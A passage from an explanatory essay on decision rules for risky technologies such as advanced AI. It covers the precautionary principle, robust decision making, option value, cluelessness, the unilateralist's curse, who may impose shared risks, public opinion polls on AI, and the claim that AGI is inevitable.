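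Steel's own repair of the principle has three parts. First, uncertainty should not be a reason for inaction in the face of a serious threat. Second, every use of the principle should specify how bad the harm must be, how much evidence there must be for it, and what precaution follows. Third, the precaution should be proportionate, which Steel defines as both consistent and efficient. A precaution is consistent if the version of the principle that supports it does not also count against it. It is efficient if it is the least costly of the consistent precautions.

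Suppose the precautionary principle rules out any option that could possibly cause a loss of 1,000. It then rules out both building now and never building, but it allows delay, so it avoids the paralysis Sunstein describes, in which every option is forbidden.

If the harm is instead any loss of 100 or more, this version counts against all three options. We then require stronger evidence of harm before ruling an option out, until some option passes. If scientists have evidence that the technology is dangerous but can only speculate about the other disaster, never building is the only option left. So a stricter safety target can change the answer from delaying the technology to never building it. The logic is still sound, but the conclusion depends largely on the choice of target, which is a question of values.

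All these repairs treat missing probabilities as the main reason for caution. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that the precautionary principle is better founded on a dislike of risk than on a dislike of unknown odds. Someone who dislikes risk gives bad outcomes extra weight even when the odds are known. For example, they might start from the worst outcome and multiply each improvement by the square of the chance of doing at least that well. They would then value an even chance of 0 or 100 at 25, although its expected value is 50. In the technology table, if danger and need are equally likely, this person would prefer delay to building whenever each chance was above about 1.6%. That limit is half the one for someone who follows expected value. On this view, better forecasts would not end the disagreement between cautious and bold people.

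### Robust decision making

The rules so far choose among a fixed set of options. Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND developed a different approach in the early 2000s, called robust decision making. Analysts usually try to agree on a forecast and then find the best plan for it. Lempert's group starts with a plan and looks for the futures in which it would fail. The process has five steps:

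1. Analysts and the people affected list the possible actions, the facts they are unsure of and the results they care about. They build a computer model that connects them.
2. They run each plan through hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions, without deciding how likely each combination is.
3. They search the results for what the failures have in common.
4. They change the plan to deal with those conditions, often by choosing warning signs to watch for and deciding in advance how to respond.
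5. They compare the revised plans, including what each gives up, and repeat the process if none is good enough.

In one application, researchers tested a southern Californian water agency's long-term plan and found that it became very expensive mainly when three things happened together: rainfall dropped sharply, climate change reduced imported water more than expected, and less rain soaked into the ground. The agency could prepare for that combination without settling how fast the climate would change.

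The invented table illustrates the process. Delay yields −200 if the technology is dangerous, because researchers have not finished making it safe, and −100 if people need it, because engineers start too late. The government might therefore spend more on safety research during the delay and keep a team ready to build quickly if another disaster approaches. Suppose this revised plan yields 70 if the technology is benign, −50 if it is dangerous and −20 if people need it. The worst case improves from −200 to −50, and the largest regret falls from 200 to 120. If the technology is benign, the revised plan yields 10 less than the original delay. A government that was 98% sure the technology was benign would still prefer to build now, since the revised plan has an expected value of about 68.

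Lempert's method lets people postpone the argument about probabilities, but not always avoid it. By the last step they know which conditions would ruin a plan, so they can ask whether those conditions are likely enough to be worth preparing for, which is easier than forecasting everything. If a plan succeeds in 900 of 1,000 computer runs, that does not mean it has a 90% chance of success, because analysts chose the runs to explore the possibilities, and some of those futures may be far more likely than others.

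The search also can't find a danger that nobody put into the model. And a plan that relies on warning signs fails if none appear before the catastrophe.

### The value of waiting for information

There may be a further reason to delay a decision that is hard to reverse. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open "option value". Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed how it arises in deciding whether to develop a wilderness. People who preserve the land can still develop it if they later learn that development would be worthwhile, but once they develop it they can't restore it, even if they learn that it was precious.

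Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, analysed a planned ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain future values with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often. This case for waiting holds even for planners who do not mind risk.

Suppose that a technology has an 80% chance of being worth 100 and a 20% chance of costing 200. Building it now is worth

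0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 200 = 40.

Now suppose that waiting reduces the benefit by 10% but reveals whether the technology is harmful. The government builds only if it is not, so waiting is worth

0.9 × 0.8 × 100 = 72.

Waiting is better by 32 because it allows learning before the decision. The information need not be perfect. If a study detects a harmful technology with probability d and never classifies a good one as harmful, waiting is worth 0.9 × (40 + 40d). This exceeds 40 whenever d is above about 11%, so even a study that would miss most harmful technologies could justify the delay.

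Waiting helps, however, only if people learn something from it. Sometimes they can discover a harm only by building the technology, just as doctors learned of some blood groups only by giving transfusions. In that case, a government that waits faces the same gamble later, worth 0.9 × 40 = 36 instead of 40, and would do better to build now. The value of learning also explains why the best length of wait in Bostrom's timing model depends on how quickly safety research progresses.

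A small trial can sometimes provide the information. If a trial costs 5 and does a tenth of the full harm when the technology is dangerous, its expected cost is 5 + 0.2 × 20 = 9. The government can then build at full scale if the trial goes well, so the whole plan is worth 72 − 9 = 63. This is much better than building at full scale immediately, provided a small version does proportionately less harm.

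Information is also worthless to someone who would ignore it. A company that would launch its product whatever a study found gains nothing by waiting for the results. A pause therefore has option value only if those who order it are able and willing to stop for good when the news is bad.

Rivals can remove the advantage of waiting too. Suppose a rival is certain to build the technology during the wait. If the technology is benign, the rival takes most of the market and leaves the developer with 30. If it is harmful, the developer still loses 200. Waiting is then worth 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 200 = −16, so building now is better. If the rival builds with probability r, waiting is worth 72 − 88r, which is more than 40 when r is below about 36%, so waiting can still be better when a rival might build. This calculation leaves out any danger that a second builder adds, and in a race there is often some.

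Waiting can also be irreversible, since people may die before a treatment arrives. Arrow and Fisher's wilderness example was easier in this respect, because preserving the land ruled out no important options. For a technology that people might need quickly, the most flexible plan may be to develop the knowledge and equipment without deploying anything, but this could also make the technology easier for others to copy.

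The 1974 papers dealt with simple choices, such as whether to develop a piece of land. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the preference for flexibility holds more widely than many economists had thought, but fails when people are very reluctant to accept less now in return for more later. Very poor people might be in that position, since they may be unable to give up a benefit today for better information in ten years.

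### Cluelessness about the long run

Even a perfect study of a technology's immediate effects would leave its effects over centuries unknown. Philosophers call this problem cluelessness. Suppose building a technology does 100 units of good in the next 50 years, and its later effects could be anywhere between 10,000 units of harm and 10,000 units of good. Someone who cares equally about all periods can hardly base a decision on the 100 units.

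In a 2016 paper, the philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguished a harmless form of the problem, which she calls simple cluelessness, from a troubling one. A person who stops to help a stranger cross the road delays a few drivers, which may change when they conceive children and so who is born. The effects could be enormous, but there is no more reason to expect them to be bad than good, so it is reasonable to ignore them.

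Complex cluelessness arises when people have real reasons to expect large effects in both directions and cannot weigh them against each other. Preventing child deaths from malaria, for example, may affect population growth, which may in turn affect wages, the environment and political stability for generations. There are serious arguments both that these effects are good and that they are bad, so nobody can assume that they cancel out. Transformative technologies often create the same problem. Life extension could make people care more about the distant future, but it could also keep dictators in power for centuries.

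In a 2021 paper, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen considered people whose evidence supports a range of probabilities instead of a single figure. Under a permissive rule called maximality, they may choose any option unless some alternative has a higher expected value on every probability in the range. Mogensen argued that, because the long-run effects are so uncertain, this rule may not even require a donor who wants to do the most good to prefer a charity that prevents malaria to one that grants wishes to sick children.

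Applied to the invented table, maximality can permit everything:

| Chance of benign, dangerous, needed | Best option by expected value |
|---|---|
| 98%, 1%, 1% | Build now |
| 90%, 5%, 5% | Delay |
| 49%, 50%, 1% | Never |

If someone's evidence is too weak to exclude any of these rows, all three options are acceptable. A stricter rule would have to favour one row over the others, which the evidence does not support. Many people will still reject the rule because a government needs more help than that.

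Cluelessness is an equal problem for enthusiasts and opponents. Anyone who claims a duty to build a technology, or to refuse it, because of its effects over the next million years needs to know whether those effects are good or bad overall. Preventing extinction may be an exception. Most effects of a decision become hard to predict as they mix with countless other causes over time, but extinction is permanent, so at least that consequence is predictable. Even then, the case for preventing it depends on believing that humanity's future would be good on the whole, or that its survival matters for another reason.

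Some comparisons can be made without knowing any probabilities. Suppose a delay during which nobody studies the technology yields 75, −900 or −150 where the original delay yields 80, −200 or −100. The idle delay is worse in every column, so no estimate of the odds could justify choosing it over the original. In practice, this favours cheap precautions such as locks on dangerous equipment, though a strong sceptic could doubt even their effects over a thousand years.

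Duties that do not depend on adding up consequences also apply when the long-run effects are unknown. A company that promised to let inspectors in can't break that promise on the grounds that nobody knows how inspections will affect the distant future. Likewise, if it is wrong to expose people to a serious danger without giving them a say, it remains wrong despite this uncertainty.

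## Who may decide, and how to judge claims of necessity

A government that has chosen a decision rule may still not be entitled to decide for everyone. Who decides also affects how good the decision is. Even if everyone able to release a technology cares only about the common good, letting each of them decide alone leads to too many releases. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016).

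### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose ten laboratories could each publish instructions for making a dangerous virus. Publication would do more harm than good, but each laboratory has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it beneficial. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. This can happen even if no laboratory is reckless or selfish. The most optimistic laboratory decides the outcome, and its estimate is likely to be further from the truth when there are more laboratories.

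In the general model, each actor estimates the value of an action as V + d, where V is the true value and d is a random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. If V is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a single actor wrongly goes ahead 16% of the time. With four actors, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%, and with ten it is 82%.

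In 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin imported one or two dozen rabbits to Australia, expecting them to do little harm. Many other people could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

The curse also works in reverse when any one actor can block a project. If ten countries must all ratify a good treaty, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it bad, the treaty fails 65% of the time. Giving everyone a veto over dangerous technologies would prevent some disasters but also block many good projects.

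### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity as a remedy. People who could start or block a project alone should become less willing to do so, until the curse disappears. They can share their evidence with the others. They can discount their own optimism, as careful auction bidders do because the winner is often whoever most overestimated the item's value. Or they can keep their own opinion but let the group decide, which Bostrom and colleagues sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought".

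In mid-1974, American microbiologists decided as a group to stop research that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss its safety together. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the work.

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* examines how much discounting your own judgement can achieve by itself. Your choice to publish matters only if nobody else publishes, and in that case the others probably judged publication harmful, which is a reason to doubt your own judgement. But if everyone reasons this way and stays silent, you can't learn what they think from their silence, so you again have reason to follow your own judgement. The solution is to act on a favourable judgement only some of the time.

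Suppose there are 15 actors, each with a 75% chance of judging correctly, and that a harmful release is as bad as a missed benefit. Each should then act on a favourable judgement about 15% of the time. The model gives these results:

| How the 15 actors decide | Chance that a harmful action goes ahead | Chance that a good action never happens |
|---|---|---|
| Each follows its own judgement | 99% | Almost 0% |
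| Each discounts its own optimism | 43% | 18% |
| Majority vote | 2% | 2% |

Voting does so well because the actors make their mistakes independently. If all 15 relied on the same faulty study, they would probably make the same mistake, and a vote would not correct it.

Conformity would also block some good actions. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. Most colleagues with access to the papers would presumably have voted against leaking them. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* adds the examples of Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands. Suppose each of ten people has a 30% chance of recognising that an idea is good. If any of them may act alone, there is a 97% chance that someone does, but a majority vote would approve the idea only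 5% of the time.

Tubman is a weaker counterexample than Semmelweis. The unilateralist's curse arises when people who want the common good disagree about how to achieve it, whereas slaveholders were protecting their own interests and enslaved people had no vote. Bostrom and colleagues similarly suggest that a wider vote, including people outside the government, might have supported Ellsberg. They add that people may remember successful mavericks better than failed ones.

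Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, argues that existing institutions often deal with the problem. For example, a chemist who finds a promising malaria drug can pass it on despite doubts about its safety, because later trials will look for side effects. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare but extreme dangers, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and that future AI belongs in all three groups. This is a sensible limit on the principle, because doctors can test and drop a mistaken theory about hand-washing, but no one can recall a released virus.

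### What entitles anyone to impose a shared risk

A vote among those able to build a technology leaves out most of the people it could harm. In one of Bostrom and colleagues' examples, two of the three actors able to carry out a project favour it, but almost all of the millions it would affect are opposed. Such a vote may also be biased towards building, because people who thought the technology a bad idea never acquired the means to build it. For example, a vote among the leading AI companies would exclude every researcher who refused to join one because they thought the technology should not be built.

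Consent is the most obvious justification for exposing people to danger, and it works for a volunteer in a vaccine trial. But requiring it from everyone on Earth would amount to banning a risky technology, as Häggström accepts. People also don't usually demand consent for small risks. Most pedestrians, for example, accept that drivers endanger them without asking, because the danger is slight and they benefit from roads too. Neither reason clearly applies to a technology that could kill everyone and might mainly enrich its owners. Häggström would settle for a worldwide majority, but no existing institution could hold such a vote.

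An elected government has more authority to decide than a company does, because it can claim to act for all its citizens, including those who voted against it, and because voters can remove it. But only about 4% of the world's people live in the United States, and the rest cannot vote out its president. If each country decides for itself, the unilateralist's curse applies again, because the most optimistic country will allow a technology even if all the others forbid it.

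Voters also need to know what their government is doing. In 1979 the American magazine *The Progressive* published an account its staff had pieced together of how the hydrogen bomb works. The staff argued that secrecy let a small elite set nuclear policy without public scrutiny. They reasonably questioned the government's mandate, but the magazine had no mandate to make the bomb easier for other countries to build.

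Compensation can sometimes justify a risk that people did not accept, as when a factory pays its neighbours for damage. But this works only if the victims survive and the company can pay. At $250,000 for a year of life, the figure used in the earlier discussion of economic growth, 40 years of life are worth $10 million. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people would then have an expected cost of $800 trillion, about seven times the world's yearly output. Even if each life were worth a tenth as much, the cost would be $80 trillion.

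Compensation is more realistic for smaller harms, such as lost jobs. In a profile by the *New York Times* reporter Cade Metz, reprinted by NZ Herald (2023), Altman described a plan for OpenAI to capture much of the world's wealth by creating AGI and then redistribute it. He was not sure how the company would do this, but said he felt "the AGI can help with that". Under this plan, the company that caused the harm would also decide how much it owed.

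Refusing a technology needs justification too. A dying patient who wants a treatment has not agreed to a ban on developing it, and no one compensates the patient's family. The lack of consent therefore counts against both building and banning. It counts more against whichever choice later generations could not reverse, since they would never get to decide for themselves.

### What opinion surveys can settle

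In a February 2026 survey, 63% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly, 19% said its pace was about right, 2% said it was too slow and 16% were not sure (Pew Research Center, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026).

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September poll of 2,140 adults by the research centre AP-NORC, in which 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too fast. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) gives the other answers as "about right" (27%) and "too slow" (8%). These shares total 99%, so almost nobody was counted as unsure. The "too fast" share had barely changed since February, while the other two had grown. This may mean that unsure people do not lean towards "too fast" when they have to choose, though opinions could also have shifted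 in those seven months.

In June, Pew Research Center (2026) asked how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made people feel. 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% by August 2023 and has hardly moved since, although AI has changed greatly. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys. The wording and answer options affected the numbers, but negative views outnumbered positive ones in every survey.

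Such answers are poor evidence of how dangerous AI is. Studies cited by Fisher and Severini have repeatedly found that people without technical training understand little about how it works. Eileen Yam of Pew told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that Pew avoids technical terms such as "algorithmic bias" in its surveys, and that on some questions about a fifth of people say they are not sure. People who say "too fast" may also be thinking of different dangers, such as unemployment or extinction. In Pew's June survey, 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years.

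Whether a 1% chance of disaster is worth taking is only partly a technical question. An engineer can estimate how likely a dam is to burst, but the estimate does not settle how much danger the people living below it should accept for cheaper electricity. Experts' predictions also depend on more than technical knowledge. Fisher and Severini cite the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who thinks optimists and pessimists differ mainly in temperament and attributes his own worry to being "mildly depressed".

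Polls are therefore better evidence of how much risk people will accept than of how large the risk is. They also show that people have little confidence in any of the likely decision-makers:

- In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, 65% said that the government had done "too little" to regulate AI.
- In a Fox News poll, 63% of registered voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate it properly.
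- In AP-NORC's September poll, 39% trusted neither main party to handle AI well.
- Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that only 27% trusted businesses to use it responsibly.

The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on AI, asked Americans who should make decisions about developing superhuman AI. Respondents preferred international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations to technology companies.

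All these polls cover only the United States. Gallup found that people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to be more fearful of AI (reported in Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*). American answers may therefore be a poor guide to what people in poorer countries want.

### How belief in inevitability can make itself true

Suppose a technology costs $100 billion to develop and ten investors have $20 billion each. At least five must take part, so each invests only if they expect at least four others to. Their shared belief about whether the technology will arrive then makes itself true, because they all invest if they think it is inevitable and none invest if they think it will never happen.

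A confident promise about a technology attracts money, skilled people and public acceptance, all of which make the promise easier to keep. *The Compulsory Imaginary* draws on sociological research into this effect to examine essays by Altman and Amodei. The paper adds that if AGI seems to be the next stage of history, slower or more public ways of developing it look outdated without anyone having to argue against them.

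Governments can produce the same effect. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) describes research on policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, all of which presented AI as inevitable. Those researchers warned of a "lock-in", in which governments need returns on their investments and need to fulfil their promises.

Belief in inevitability can also discourage opponents, since few people will spend years campaigning for a ban they think must fail. But it does not always change what people want. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, a majority expected superhuman AI to be developed, yet just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers could prove that advanced AI was safe. But supporting a pause in a survey takes little effort, so the survey does not show how many people would campaign for one.

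Predictions of doom can also help bring about what they predict, as Nielsen suspects early warnings about AI did. According to Metz's profile of Altman, Yudkowsky's writings played key roles in the creation of both OpenAI and DeepMind. Many researchers at the leading laboratories believed they understood the dangers better than anyone else and so were the best people to build the technology. But warnings can prompt people to prevent the danger. In 2023, less than two weeks after prominent AI researchers signed a statement on the risk of extinction, the UN Secretary-General proposed steps towards governing AI internationally.

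Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that AI enthusiasts, people who fear extinction and critics of AI's present harms all treat its path as fixed. They base this partly on one text from each group, but the texts don't fully support it. The text from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which fears extinction, calls for international action to halt or strictly control the work, which would be pointless if nothing could stop it. The text from the Distributed AI Research Institute, which represents the critics, says that communities can refuse harmful systems.

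*The Compulsory Imaginary* covers only two essays and acknowledges that its method cannot show whether readers found them convincing. Studies of rhetoric also have a more general limit, because a claim can be true even if the person making it benefits from it.

A company's claim that its product is inevitable is weak evidence that it is, because the company has a reason to say so either way. Suppose it would make the claim 95% of the time if the claim were true and 90% of the time if it were false. Someone who started out thinking the claim 50% likely to be true should move only to 51% after hearing it. If the company also gives arguments, critics still have to answer them.

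The same applies to people who profit from fear, as the investor Marc Andreessen accuses some heads of AI companies of doing.

### The reversal test

People may also prefer the status quo simply because they are used to it. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a survey in which two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with a much more reliable supply than the other, chose between six combinations of reliability and price. In the group with the reliable supply, 60% preferred the service they already had and only 6% chose the cheaper, less reliable one. In the other group, 58% preferred their less reliable service and only 6% chose the more reliable one.

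Bostrom and Ord propose a test for this bias, which applies to anything people could increase or decrease, such as intelligence or lifespan. Someone who thinks an increase would be bad considers whether a decrease would be good. If they think that would be bad too, they need to explain why the present level is best, since it would be a coincidence if we were already there.

Sometimes there is a good reason to keep things as they are. Evolution has probably given the human heart about the right size. A change may also be more trouble than it is worth, which could be a reason for Americans to keep their old units of measurement. Or the possible losses from a change may outweigh the possible gains.

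The test can expose a bias towards refusing a technology. Hans Jonas doubted that a cure for ageing would be good, because a world without death would have no room for newcomers. One can reply by asking whether people should die earlier to make room for more newcomers. Someone who says no has to explain why the present lifespan strikes the right balance.

Bostrom and Ord add a second version for people who object to the disruption a change would cause. To adapt it to lifespan, suppose a new virus shortens everyone's life by ten years, and doctors have a safe treatment that permanently adds ten years. Most people would take it. If the virus later died out, they would live ten years longer than people do now. Hardly anyone would want to bring the virus back to restore the old lifespan, which suggests that people should welcome the treatment even without the virus.

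The test can also expose a bias in favour of building. An executive may think it would be disastrous to slow AI down, but also not want it to advance twice as fast. They have to explain why competition between a few companies has produced the right speed. The 27% of Americans who told AP-NORC that the pace was about right have to explain the same thing. Yudkowsky and Soares, who want to stop work on superintelligence, pass the test, as do the Mechanize founders, who want faster automation. They cannot all be right, so a view can pass the test and still be wrong.

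Bostrom and Ord accept that the test is less conclusive for very large changes, because the best level is more likely to lie within a wide range than a narrow one. Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer situations than they thought, and that they overlooked a way to justify preferring the present. Bostrom and Ord also applied the test to an enhancement that they assumed was medically safe. Someone who opposes superintelligence because it might kill everyone has a much stronger argument from risk, because extinction, unlike a small mistake, is irreversible.

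### Five questions for any claim of necessity

When someone says that a technology must be developed, it helps to ask:

1. In which sense is it necessary: inevitable, strategically necessary or morally necessary?
2. By when?
3. Would the claim still hold if the people who believe it acted otherwise?
4. Who gains if others accept it?
5. What would refute it?

Over dinner in 2019, Altman told Metz that "technology happens because it is possible" and compared OpenAI to the Manhattan Project. Microsoft had agreed to invest $1 billion in the company a few days earlier.

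Altman was claiming that the technology was inevitable, not that a rival would otherwise get there first or that it would be wrong to forgo it. According to the profile, he was paraphrasing Oppenheimer, but a well-known remark of Oppenheimer's is about discovery. Today in Science History, a collection of quotations, quotes him as saying that the deep things in science "are found because it was possible to find them". Discovering how to split the atom did not oblige anyone to build a bomb. Italy's decades without reactors and the ban on blinding lasers also show that a technology is not inevitable just because it is possible.

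The remark gives no timeframe. If it means that people will build most useful things eventually, it is close to Bostrom's completion conjecture and is little help in predicting the next 20 years.

Altman's behaviour suggests that the technology depended on what people did. He had spent months negotiating the contract with Microsoft, which would have been unnecessary if the technology were bound to be built just because it was possible. If OpenAI alone had given up, another company might well have taken its place, since Google and Meta were developing similar systems by the time it built ChatGPT. But if every investor and researcher who thought AGI was inevitable had worked on something else, AGI might have taken decades longer. OpenAI's contracts also let its board shut the technology down at any time, though if someone else would build AGI anyway, that right could stop only OpenAI's version.

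OpenAI gained from the belief that the technology was inevitable, because investors prefer to back something that is certain to happen. The belief also makes developers seem less responsible for the results, though neither benefit shows that it is false. Altman himself may have had little to gain financially, since he told Metz in 2023 that he held no stake in the company.

A technology that people could have built and strongly wanted, but left alone, would refute the claim. As with the Mechanize founders' claim, someone would have to set a deadline in advance for building it. AI has advanced greatly since 2019, as Altman expected, but companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on it, so its progress fits equally well with the view that technology happens because people pay for it.

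Altman could have said instead that if investors kept funding the work and governments did not stop it, some company would build AGI by 2030. Anyone could check that forecast in 2030, and until then investors and governments could change the conditions it depends on.
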